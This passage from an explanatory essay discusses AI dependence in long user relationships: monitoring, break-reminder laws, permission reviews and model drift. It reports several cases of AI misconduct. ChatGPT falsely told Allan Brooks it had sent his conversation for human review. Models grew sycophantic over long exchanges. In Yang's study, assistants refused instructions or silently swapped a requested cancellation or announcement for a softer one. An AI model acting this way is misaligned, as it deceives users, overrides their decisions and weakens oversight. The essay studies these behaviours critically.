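OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. To measure this emotional reliance, the company looks for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.2 million people.

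OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent of users showing attachment each week can't measure drift, because it doesn't show whether they are the same people. The rate would be the same whether 1.2 million people were attached all year or a different 1.2 million were attached each week. OpenAI also reports that an update cut undesirable replies in such conversations by about 80 percent, but that measures the model's behaviour rather than whether any users became less attached.

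OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system that does link conversations. A model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation where a request would otherwise look harmless. In OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. The summaries cover only these acute dangers, so they would not record Ruth's growing habit of asking the system what to do, but they show that a provider can carry a warning from one conversation to the next.

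The system's behaviour can also change while the user stays much the same. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) measured companion chatbots' responses to the same users week by week. Over four weeks, the chatbots probed less when users seemed vulnerable, although the mix of users' vulnerable states did not detectably change. Monitoring only the users would have missed this change. However, users might have disclosed more within each state, which the study could only partly check.

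*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the system's replies. Its detectors look for eight behaviours, including claims to have emotions, promises of unconditional agreement, and suggestions that the system can replace human relationships. In a test on replies labelled by a person, 86 percent of the best detector's flags were correct and it found 76 percent of the cases, both averaged over the eight behaviours. The Microsoft researchers don't treat a single flag as evidence of harm. They want to add flags up over time, and found that flags clustered within conversations far more than chance would produce. This approach requires less analysis of what users write, but it doesn't show whether a user believed a reply or laughed at it.

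### What simulated relationships add

Real relationships take months to observe, so some researchers simulate them. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models talk to simulated children, adolescents and young adults for 30 simulated days. A language model scored the safety of each day's conversation from 0 to 4. The average score over the 30 days was at least as high as the day-one score in 37.5 to 55.6 percent of trials, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days.

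The measure gives this conclusion less support than it seems to. If a model's score merely fluctuated around a constant level, its later average would fall below its first score in about half of all trials by chance. The average across the six models was 47 percent, close to that figure. Some models may well get worse over a month, but comparing their average scores in the first and last weeks would give better evidence.

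*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) provides clearer evidence of change within a single conversation. Concerning chatbot behaviour increased as conversations with simulated users went on, most steeply when the user showed signs of mania or psychosis. Some conversations got worse gradually, some were bad almost from the start, and others got worse and then recovered. A monitor that reacted only to the worst moment would treat a conversation that recovered like one that kept deteriorating.

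### A detector for gradual change

Statisticians have a simple method, called a cumulative sum, for detecting small changes that persist. Suppose Ruth delegated 20 percent of her decisions during her baseline period. The monitor allows her 5 percentage points of ordinary variation, so only a share above 0.25 counts as an excess. Each week it updates a running total:

new total = old total + this week's share − 0.20 − 0.05

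If the result is negative, the monitor sets the total to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.30.

| Week | Share delegated | Amount above 0.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 (alarm) |

No single week is dramatic, but the weeks together trigger the alarm in week four. One hectic week at 0.50 would add only 0.25 to the total, which would return to zero after five ordinary weeks at 0.20.

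The baseline has to stay fixed. If the monitor used Ruth's average over the previous four weeks instead, and the share of decisions she delegates rose by one percentage point a week, each week would be only 2.5 points above the average, which is within the allowance. The alarm would never sound, even though she would be delegating 72 percent of her decisions after a year. With a fixed baseline of 0.20, the alarm would sound in week 13. But Ruth may change her work for good reasons, such as taking on a fourth restaurant, and a fixed baseline would then produce alarms until somebody reset it. Ruth herself should decide whether she wants the new level.

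The detector also raises false alarms. If Ruth makes 20 decisions a week and has a steady one-in-five chance of delegating each, she will sometimes delegate seven or eight by luck. With these settings, luck alone would trigger an alarm about once every two and a half years. That seems tolerable for Ruth, but a provider with a million similar users would get more than 7,000 false alarms a week.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a delegated decision. "Which of these two letters is clearer?" and "Should I drop this client?" both ask for a choice, but Ruth gives up much more control with the second. A language model would have to classify such requests, and if the provider replaced that model, Ruth's measured share of delegated decisions could jump even if her behaviour stayed the same.

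### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, or 760 in a million. A classifier that catches 95 percent of real cases (its sensitivity) would flag 722 of these. If it correctly passes 99 percent of the other 999,240 conversations (its specificity), it would also raise 9,992 false alarms. Fewer than 7 percent of its alarms would be correct.

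OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease. Raising specificity to 99.9 percent would cut false alarms to about 1,000, and 42 percent of alarms would be correct.

Published accuracy figures can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets in which one turn in five showed the behaviour. A detector that caught 90 percent of the cases in such a set, and was right in 90 percent of its flags, would wrongly flag 2.5 percent of the other turns. But claims that the AI was uniquely able to meet the user's needs appeared in only 16 of the 12,726 user turns in the full collection. At the same error rates, the detector would find about 14 of them and raise about 318 false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues warn against applying their test figures to ordinary use.

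Linking a user's conversations can reduce false alarms while still catching most real cases. Someone with 20 unremarkable conversations a month has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm from a classifier with 99 percent specificity. If the provider acts only after three alarms, that chance falls to about 0.1 percent. A user who shows the pattern in five of her 20 conversations would still trigger at least three alarms more than 99 percent of the time.

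This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which is often untrue. A novelist who uses the system to write letters from a lonely character could set off the same false alarm every night. Nguyen and colleagues had to remove 41 transcripts of role-played stories by hand before studying the rest.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what follows an alarm. If the alarm is false, a private question to the user does little harm, but a message to her family could do a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify. Both automated systems and trained reviewers assess the case. The human review should remove many false alarms, but it also means that strangers may learn about a private crisis.

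### The Allan Brooks case

Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered an enormously important mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the episode took up 300 hours over about three weeks and that Brooks had no history of mental illness.

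Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) that OpenAI's own safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had developed these classifiers for its research with MIT and released them publicly. According to Futurism, they flagged more than 85 percent of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that Brooks was unique.

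Adler ran the classifiers after the episode, so their flags don't prove that OpenAI received warnings while it was happening. Futurism notes that the company had not said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The figures also lack a comparison with other users. If ChatGPT had shown unwavering agreement in 70 percent of its messages to everyone that month, a rate of 85 percent would be a poor way to pick out Brooks.

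Brooks's own attempts to raise the alarm provide stronger evidence. When he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it claimed to have sent it for human review, but OpenAI later confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do so. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological effect on him. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. When he asked for the case to go to the trust and safety team, he got another generic message, about chatbots' mistakes. He sent further details, but again there was no sign that anyone able to act had read them.

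OpenAI already had a detailed report from Brooks himself, so a better classifier would not have fixed this. Someone needed the responsibility and authority to respond. Brooks eventually broke free with the help of Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot that was, in Emerson's terms, an alternative still available to him.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks. One case can't show how often reports go unanswered, but it suggests that a provider should publish the number of alarms, what it did in response, and how quickly.

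### What monitoring reveals about the user

A monitor that links Ruth's conversations would let the provider learn how often she defers, whether she has anyone else to ask, and how upset she gets during an outage. A company could use the same facts to estimate how much it could raise her price before she left. Dorri and Zwick's concern about accumulated vulnerability applies directly, since the monitor is meant to find the periods when a user is easiest to influence.

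Providers can limit what they keep and how they use it. OpenAI says it stores safety summaries for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns, and doesn't use them for general personalisation. The summaries can still be wrong, which could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations.

The change detector needs much less information. The monitor has to keep only Ruth's baseline and running total, and can discard each week's classifications after adding them up. Even those two numbers are personal, so the provider should keep them from the staff who set prices or try to increase use. Ruth should also be able to see them, switch the monitor off and delete its records.

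### Who should do the monitoring

The provider can monitor all its users and change the system when it finds a problem, but it sees only how they use its own product. If Ruth moved half her questions to a rival, her dependence on AI would appear to fall even though she relied on it as much as before. The provider also earns money from heavy use and decides which results to publish. In a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warns that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

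A monitor on Ruth's device could cover every system she uses without sending her conversations to any of their providers. Nguyen and colleagues kept donated transcripts private in a similar way, by running open-source models locally, though on the researchers' equipment. A monitor can also show its results directly to the user. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a panel that displays a risk level and a reason, and highlights the relevant passages. The panel sends the transcript to a separate language model, so privacy depends on where that model runs. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested a display of how a chatbot's behaviour shifts during a conversation, and reports that it helped people judge that behaviour more accurately. However, the chats lasted only ten minutes, and such a display needs access to the model's internal activity,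 which a provider may not grant.

The main weakness of a monitor that reports only to the user is that the user can ignore it. One user might welcome a note that she now delegates twice as much to the AI as she did in spring, but someone who believes that only the chatbot understands him may take the same note as proof that others want to separate him from it.

Outside auditors have no stake in the product or the relationship, but they usually can't see real conversations. They can study transcripts that users donate, as Adler did, or talk to the system through simulated users. If they simulate users, they need to test the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost always test the interface for software developers instead. It compares the product with that interface in 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

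Ruth's device is the best place to track her habits, because the record can stay with her and cover her use of rival products. The provider should monitor its system's replies, which it can correct for everyone. Auditors could check the provider by holding long conversations in which a simulated user becomes steadily more dependent, then asking to see which alarms the provider's system raised and how its staff responded.

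## What periodic review and required breaks can do

A scheduled interruption comes after a set number of hours or on a set date, so unlike monitoring, it doesn't depend on an alarm or on anyone noticing a problem.

The table shows four kinds of interruption as Ruth would meet them.

| Measure | What Ruth would see | What could change | Drift it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to pause | A pop-up after two hours of use | She ends the session | Sessions that keep getting longer |
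| Reminder that the system isn't human | A line at the start of a chat, repeated every few hours | How much weight she gives to its apparent care for her | Growing attachment, and the influence that comes with it |
| Review of memory and permissions | A list of what the system may do and what it has stored | She narrows or removes an item | Control she gave up one setting at a time |
| Trial period without the system | A task, a day or two weeks on her own | She returns to her own skill and to other people | Growing dependence |

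The two reminders don't change the arrangement. If Ruth closes the pop-up and carries on, the system can still read her email and still follows her instruction not to argue about prices. A review can change both the access and the instruction, but it can't bring back a skill she has stopped using. A trial period might, though it would take much more time.

### Recurring notices in California, New York and China

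The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond like a human, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. When a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must show a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. The bill doesn't require recurring reminders for adults. The provider has to tell them that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required the three-hour reminder for every user.

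*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025) requires providers to tell users of any age, at the start of an interaction, that they aren't communicating with a human, though this opening notice is needed only once a day. Providers must repeat the notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, but they don't have to suggest a break. The duty began on 5 November 2025 (State of New York, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

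China's measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, has translated the final text in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 18 requires providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind the user to pay attention to the time. If the provider detects signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must show a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that AI generated the content.

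Just Security describes the two-hour duty as a break reminder that applies regardless of age, but the final text is milder and requires a reminder only of usage time. The break wording fits the December 2025 draft, Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), which had providers remind users to pause. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties that signs of dependence trigger, but Article 18 applies it to any continuous use.

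| Law | Who gets the recurring notice | Interval | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the provider knows are minors | At least every three hours | People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York | Users of any age | At the start, then at least every three hours | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
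| China | Users of any age | Every two hours | Regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and in serious cases stop the service and fine the provider 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that users can't sue under New York's law. China's highest fine, for violations that have harmed someone's life or health, is about $30,000, equal to two days of New York's maximum penalty. An order to stop the service is a much greater threat to a large company than that fine.

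None of the three texts defines when use stops being continuous. A provider could restart the timer whenever a user pauses for ten minutes, so someone who chats on and off all evening might never see the notice.

Ruth would probably get no recurring notice under any of these laws. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical help. Her assistant might not qualify, since she also asks it about her brother, but she is an adult and California requires recurring notices only for minors. New York exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. It also counts a system as a companion only if, among other things, it asks unprompted questions about feelings. China excludes work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A user can gradually start confiding in a work tool without any change in its design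 or marketing, and New York's definition wouldn't cover that.

### From reminders to time limits

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which will replace the state's three-hour reminder. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversing with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported the bill.

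*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) removes SB 243's duties toward known minors. From 1 July 2027, a child's account will by default be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. The provider must also turn off push notifications and stop the chatbot from using earlier conversations in new ones, with some exceptions to the memory rule for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. Notices that the chatbot is AI will still appear "periodically", with no fixed interval.

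A provider that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the same protections, so the two-hour limit could also apply to some adults. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of its duties start in July. If the old reminder disappears in January, children in California could go six months without either protection. Prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

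A time limit works even on a child who ignores every notice. But the daily limit covers only one provider's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can open another provider's app.

A break also does little good if the chatbot talks the user out of it. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. Article 19 of the Chinese measures protects adults too. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Such a rule could have helped the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed.

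### Whether reminders reduce attachment

In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York State Assembly member Alex Bores argues that people know they are talking to AI but start to treat it as human. He says a recurring reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for it.

This is a prediction, and part of it gives reason to doubt that the notice would help. If users already know that the system isn't human, they learn nothing from the notice. It would have to work by interrupting the conversation, and a message on an unrelated subject might do that just as well.

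Many people who are growing dependent on an AI system don't use it long enough to set off a timer. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a two-hour timer would rarely have gone off for any participant.

At the other extreme, Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, so a two-hour timer could have gone off as many as 150 times. The first reminder might have sent him to bed, but by the hundredth he would probably have learned to close it. A user who thinks the fate of the world depends on him also has a strong reason to keep going.

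A reminder might also hurt a lonely user. Suppose someone talks to a companion every evening because he has nobody else. Every three hours he sees a notice that he isn't talking to a person. He already knows this, and the notice doesn't give him anyone else to talk to. He might call a cousin, but he might also just feel worse, or switch to an app without the notice. This harm is as speculative as Bores's hope, and an average across all users could hide it.

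A trial could test both by randomly assigning users of companion apps to get no notice, a notice that the system isn't human, a reminder to pause, or the same reminder with the name of a friend they chose in advance. It should measure loneliness and time with other people as well as hours of use, because a user who leaves the app feeling worse has not benefited. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups requires about 390 people in each. If only lonely users are harmed and they make up a quarter of all users, each group needs about 1,560 people to include 390 lonely ones.

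New York's recurring notices cover adults and California's don't, so researchers could also make a rougher comparison of how adult use changed in the two states after November 2025. The comparison would fail if companies showed the same notices everywhere to keep their software simple.

Official reports will help less than they could. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires annual reports limited to crisis referrals and how providers handle users' suicidal thoughts, so the state won't learn from them whether anyone took a break. China requires companion services above a certain size to assess, among other things, how long people use them, but the assessments go to provincial regulators.

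### Why the EU's oversight rule rarely applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can do so effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system because it is usually right.

The Act mostly reserves the high-risk label for safety components of regulated products and for uses with serious consequences for people, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Article 14 would probably apply if Ruth used a system to rank applicants for a kitchen job, but it wouldn't apply to her questions about her brother, however much she came to rely on the answers. The rule depends on what the system is for, so an ordinary chatbot relationship can become very unequal without being classed as high-risk.

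Even where Article 14 applies, it may not preserve an overseer's skill. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that the law can guarantee overseers a chance to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the system's mistake. These studies are better evidence of automation bias than of lost skill, since the pilots may have known how to check.

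The article recommends that employers require regular practice without the system instead of relying on good intentions. Pilots, similarly, must regularly fly without autopilot. The colonoscopy studies don't establish how much skill people lose in the long term, but regular practice would also show whether they had lost any.

### A quarterly review for Ruth

Ruth has no employer to organise reviews for her, so she puts one in her calendar for the second week of each quarter, well away from her tax deadlines. Her assistant remembers past conversations and has access to her email. For each permission and each group of memories, she notes when the assistant last used it and whether she would allow it again today.

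| Item | Last used | Would she grant it again today? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send payment reminders to customers | This morning | Yes | Keep |
| Send email to anyone else | Seven weeks ago | No, she wants to see each one first | Allow drafts only |
| Read all her email | This morning | Only the billing folders | Narrow |
| Open a former client's shared folder | Eight months ago | No | Remove |
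| Remember her invoice templates | Yesterday | Yes | Keep |
| Remember her quarrel with her brother | Last week | No | Copy, then delete |
| Follow her instruction not to argue about prices | Last week | No | Delete |

Asking whether to grant a permission again matters because the usual question, whether to remove it, favours keeping it. Ruth might see no reason to stop the assistant reading all her email. But if it asked for that access today, she would ask why it needed the messages from her doctor.

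The date of last use is helpful but can mislead. The shared folder has been open for eight months, exposing a former client's records for no benefit. A permission she needs once a year for the annual accounts could look just as idle. The riskiest item on the list is access to all her email, which the assistant uses every day.

Ruth can't fill in the dates from memory, so the provider has to show her a log. The provider should also list what it has changed since her last review, such as a new model or default setting, because she may have given a permission to a model that no longer exists.

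The Chinese measures support part of such a review. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat records, whereas the draft mentioned only deletion. Copying lets someone like Ruth keep her own record of a conversation she wants the assistant to forget. The article sets no schedule, though, so a user who doesn't think of her old records won't delete them.

Ruth then reconciles last month's account for the smallest restaurant unaided, before looking at the assistant's version. It takes her an hour, compared with 40 minutes a year ago. The two versions differ by $240, and she finds that the assistant entered a payment in the wrong month. If the mistake had been hers, she would have learned that her checks on the assistant were weaker than she thought.

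One reconciliation is very little evidence about her skill, and four tasks a year can't maintain every skill. She should choose tasks that use the skills she needs to check the assistant's work, and call her former colleague if she gets stuck, which would also keep that alternative open. An hour without the assistant is unlikely to bring the social benefits found in the two-week deactivation experiment.

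The review takes half an hour and the unaided task takes an hour. At $50 an hour, the two cost $75 a quarter, or $300 a year. If one wrong message costs her $500 in lost goodwill, the routine pays for itself by preventing one every 20 months, even without counting any value from keeping her skills.

### When the review itself becomes a habit

Ruth changed five of seven items in her first review. By the fourth, she may have nothing left to change and could start ticking "keep" without reading, as many people do with approval prompts.

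A quarterly review requires far fewer decisions, 28 a year in Ruth's case. That may slow habituation but won't necessarily prevent it, since seeing fewer prompts didn't make the participants in Yan's trial more careful. The type of question may matter more than how often reviews happen. A user can say yes to "Keep email access?" by reflex but has to think to answer "Which folders does it need?" Claude Code users turn down plans far more often than commands, which fits this idea, though plans may have more wrong with them.

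Ruth could test whether she still reads the list of permissions she reviews. A program on her own device could add a false entry that grants no real access, such as one for a bank account she has never had. If she keeps the entry, she is approving the list without reading it.

The stronger reply to the objection is to let permissions lapse unless the user renews them, so that ignoring a review ends access instead of preserving it. Suppose 100 users each have one permission they no longer need. At review time, 20 remove it, 50 ignore the review, and 30 press "keep everything". If permissions stay until someone removes them, 80 users still have the unneeded one, compared with only the 30 who pressed the button if permissions lapse.

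This works against neglect but not against reflexive renewal, and it can lead users who neglected the review to renew reflexively instead. The 50 users who ignored the review also lose the permissions they do need, so their assistants stop in the middle of a job and the users see a button that restores everything. If 40 of them press it, 70 of the 100 users will have the unneeded permission.

A better design replaces that button with a separate expiry for each permission. A permission lapses when it goes unused, and the assistant asks for it again only when it next needs it. Access to the former client's folder would then end without anyone having to decide, because the assistant has no reason to open it. But this rule would not end the assistant's access to all of Ruth's email, which it uses every day. Broad or risky permissions therefore also need a fixed end date, when the assistant must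 ask again and explain what it has used them for. Too many end dates would bring back the stream of prompts that people learn to approve without reading, so routine, low-risk permissions could continue for as long as the assistant uses them.

The provider would design the screen, and the provider benefits when users keep everything switched on. SB 1119 is one precedent for limiting that power. It bans designs that undermine users' choices in safety features for children, and from 2028 it requires providers to test whether children and parents can find and use those features. A similar test for adults could measure how many remove a permission they had said they didn't want.

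A permission that expires at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. Ruth's permission to send payment reminders might lapse on a Friday night, and she might not notice until Monday that no customer had received one. That would be a minor problem, but losing access to her records hours before a tax deadline could be serious. The assistant should warn her two weeks ahead and let her move the date. When the permission expires, it should drop to a lower level of autonomy, drafting the reminders for her to send.

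## How the system itself should behave as a relationship lengthens

Ruth reviews her assistant's permissions four times a year, but it answers her thousands of times between reviews. Each answer can make her a little more or less dependent on it, largely because of how the provider trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

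Anthropic publicly released its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026, according to Lawfare, which describes it as high-level values that don't dictate the right action in each case. The constitution's test for dependence is whether the user, on reflection, would endorse the reliance. Ruth would probably endorse never writing another spreadsheet formula, but not losing touch with her former colleague. Unlike a limit on hours, the test can therefore allow heavy use of one kind and count against light use of another.

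OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, ranked by who can override them. OpenAI (2025) added a section on real-world ties in the 27 October 2025 version, and neither users nor developers can switch that section off. The model must support a user's connections to the wider world, even if the user sees it as a companion, and may not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. If a user mentions feeling lonely, the model may offer to talk but may not say it wishes it could hold them.

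Lower-ranked rules are defaults, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some, such as tone, can change with context. Others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when someone explicitly asks, because they shouldn't "quietly drift". A year of friendly conversation may therefore make Ruth's system more casual, but it shouldn't make the system more optimistic about her clients' finances.

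This protection has a gap, because people forget their explicit instructions, as Ruth forgot the one about prices until her review.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles in December for users aged 13 to 17, such as encouraging them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there are credible risks. On 18 August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

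### Stated aims and measured behaviour

Both companies present these documents as aims. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects from its models within about three months. It also concedes that training can accidentally teach a model the wrong behaviour and can never cover every situation.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement from model to model, though a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. This is a sensible way to find rules a model breaks outright, but it is unlikely to show whether the model still follows a rule after six months with the same person.

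OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025 cut unsatisfactory responses to people in mental or emotional distress by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI wrote the standard for judging the responses and ran the tests itself, so these results need outside confirmation. Later in October, OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in the standard safety tests for future models.

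### Drift towards the user

Over a long exchange, a system may give up an accurate judgement it made at the start. Suppose Ruth asks for a forecast of next year's takings at her largest restaurant, which took $900,000 this year. The system predicts growth of 4 percent. She says that sounds low, and it offers 5. She says the owner is very determined, and it offers 6. After eight concessions the system predicts growth of 12 percent, which puts takings $72,000 above its first forecast, although Ruth has supplied no new figures.

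Each concession looks small beside the previous answer, so the system should compare each new forecast with the evidence, not with its previous forecast. If Ruth mentions a new catering contract with a theatre, the forecast should rise by as much as it would have if she had mentioned the contract in her first message.

A system can also relax its safety limits during a conversation and grant a request it declined at the start. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It was referring to older models, but chatbots in the 2026 audit with simulated users also behaved worse as conversations went on. Jain and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 suggest that a longer history may not affect every model.

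One possible cause, as Yao suggests, is the model's own earlier replies. Under the Model Spec, a model's previous messages have no authority and must not affect how it interprets higher-ranked rules. Ruth's system therefore should not treat its agreement to 11 percent as a reason to agree to 12 percent.

A model can also lose access to the start of a conversation. OpenAI explains that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process in full, so the software cuts them down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. Users may not know which parts the model can still use. If Ruth said at the start that the forecast was for a bank and had to be cautious, but the software has since dropped that remark, the system can't take it into account. A provider could reduce this risk by storing such conditions separately, or by telling users when the model can no longer access the start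 of the conversation.

### When past conversations override a new instruction

A system can also make the opposite mistake of holding a user to what she used to want. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) calls this relational schema lock-in, where an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override her current instruction without her permission.

Yang first collected 118 public reports of assistants that drew on past conversations or interfered with what users wanted. In one, a user asked for a last attempt at an image, and the assistant refused because the user had already announced several final attempts that day. It called the continued requests procrastination. These reports show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

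Yang then had six models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive defended the decision in some conversations, wavered in some, and came to regret it in others. The executive then changed direction without giving a reason and asked for a message to carry out the new decision, such as an email offering Alex the job back.

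When five of the models received the same kind of request with no earlier conversation, they wrote the message all 130 times. After the ten rounds, the six models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote it all 45 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 runs, and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first.

Even when a model wrote the message, it sometimes made changes that nobody had requested. This happened in 71 of the 197 messages, and most of the changes softened the wording but kept the decision. The changes were more serious in a second scenario, in which a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private, then asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this faithfully. Another 45 withheld the email, and 36 provided one that announced a pause or delay instead. GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.5 in this scenario,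 announced a pause or delay in 13 of 15 runs.

Some of this resistance was reasonable. A human assistant who had just heard an executive defend a dismissal at length might also ask what had changed. A silent substitution is much harder to defend than a question, since the user may never find out about it. Yang didn't test whether a one-sentence explanation would have satisfied the models. Two of them, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, mostly resisted rehiring Alex and almost never resisted the opposite decision, so they may have been acting partly on a view of the case. A further test with ten rounds of unrelated conversation would show whether length alone had any effect.

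### Whether users could still change their minds

Yang's last study tested how people respond. In a simulated investment, 360 American adults worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to back a startup. After another investor withdrew, all the participants chose to withdraw too and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant gave each participant one of six replies, which Yang had scripted and assigned at random.

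| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Finally preferred to suspend the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3 percent | 43.3 percent |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's own earlier reason | 46.8 percent | 64.5 percent |
| Questioned the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0 percent | 56.7 percent |
| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 59.6 percent | 59.6 percent |
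| Asked whether the participant wanted its view | 60.7 percent | 57.4 percent |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7 percent | 70.0 percent |

Participants in every group could insist on cancelling. Those whose assistant had questioned them, resisted or offered its view got the right letter once they repeated the instruction. Those who received the suspension letter had to spot the problem themselves. If they asked to cancel, the assistant corrected the letter, but if they asked only for a different tone, it kept the suspension. In this group, 45 of 60 people sent the suspension letter and 7 sent a cancellation. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than one that simply complied, which suggests that many noticed nothing unusual.

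Of the 45 who sent a suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so some may have changed their minds beforehand and others may have adjusted their preference to fit what they had done. Many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling, since 43.3 percent preferred suspension at the end even when the assistant had done exactly as they asked. The clearest failures are the other 11, or 18 percent of the group, who still said they wanted to cancel.

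The study shows that a substituted letter can change what people do, but it does not show how often assistants substitute one in ordinary use. Each of Yang's histories also covered only a single conversation or scenario. No one has tested whether a memory built up over months has the same effect.

### Asking the system whether to leave a job

A system that avoids both mistakes still has to decide how much of an opinion to give. Suppose Imran, a warehouse manager, has used an AI system for six months. The system has a record of 14 conversations about his own manager, who keeps changing his shifts at short notice. Imran writes that it knows him better than anyone and asks it to decide whether he should resign.

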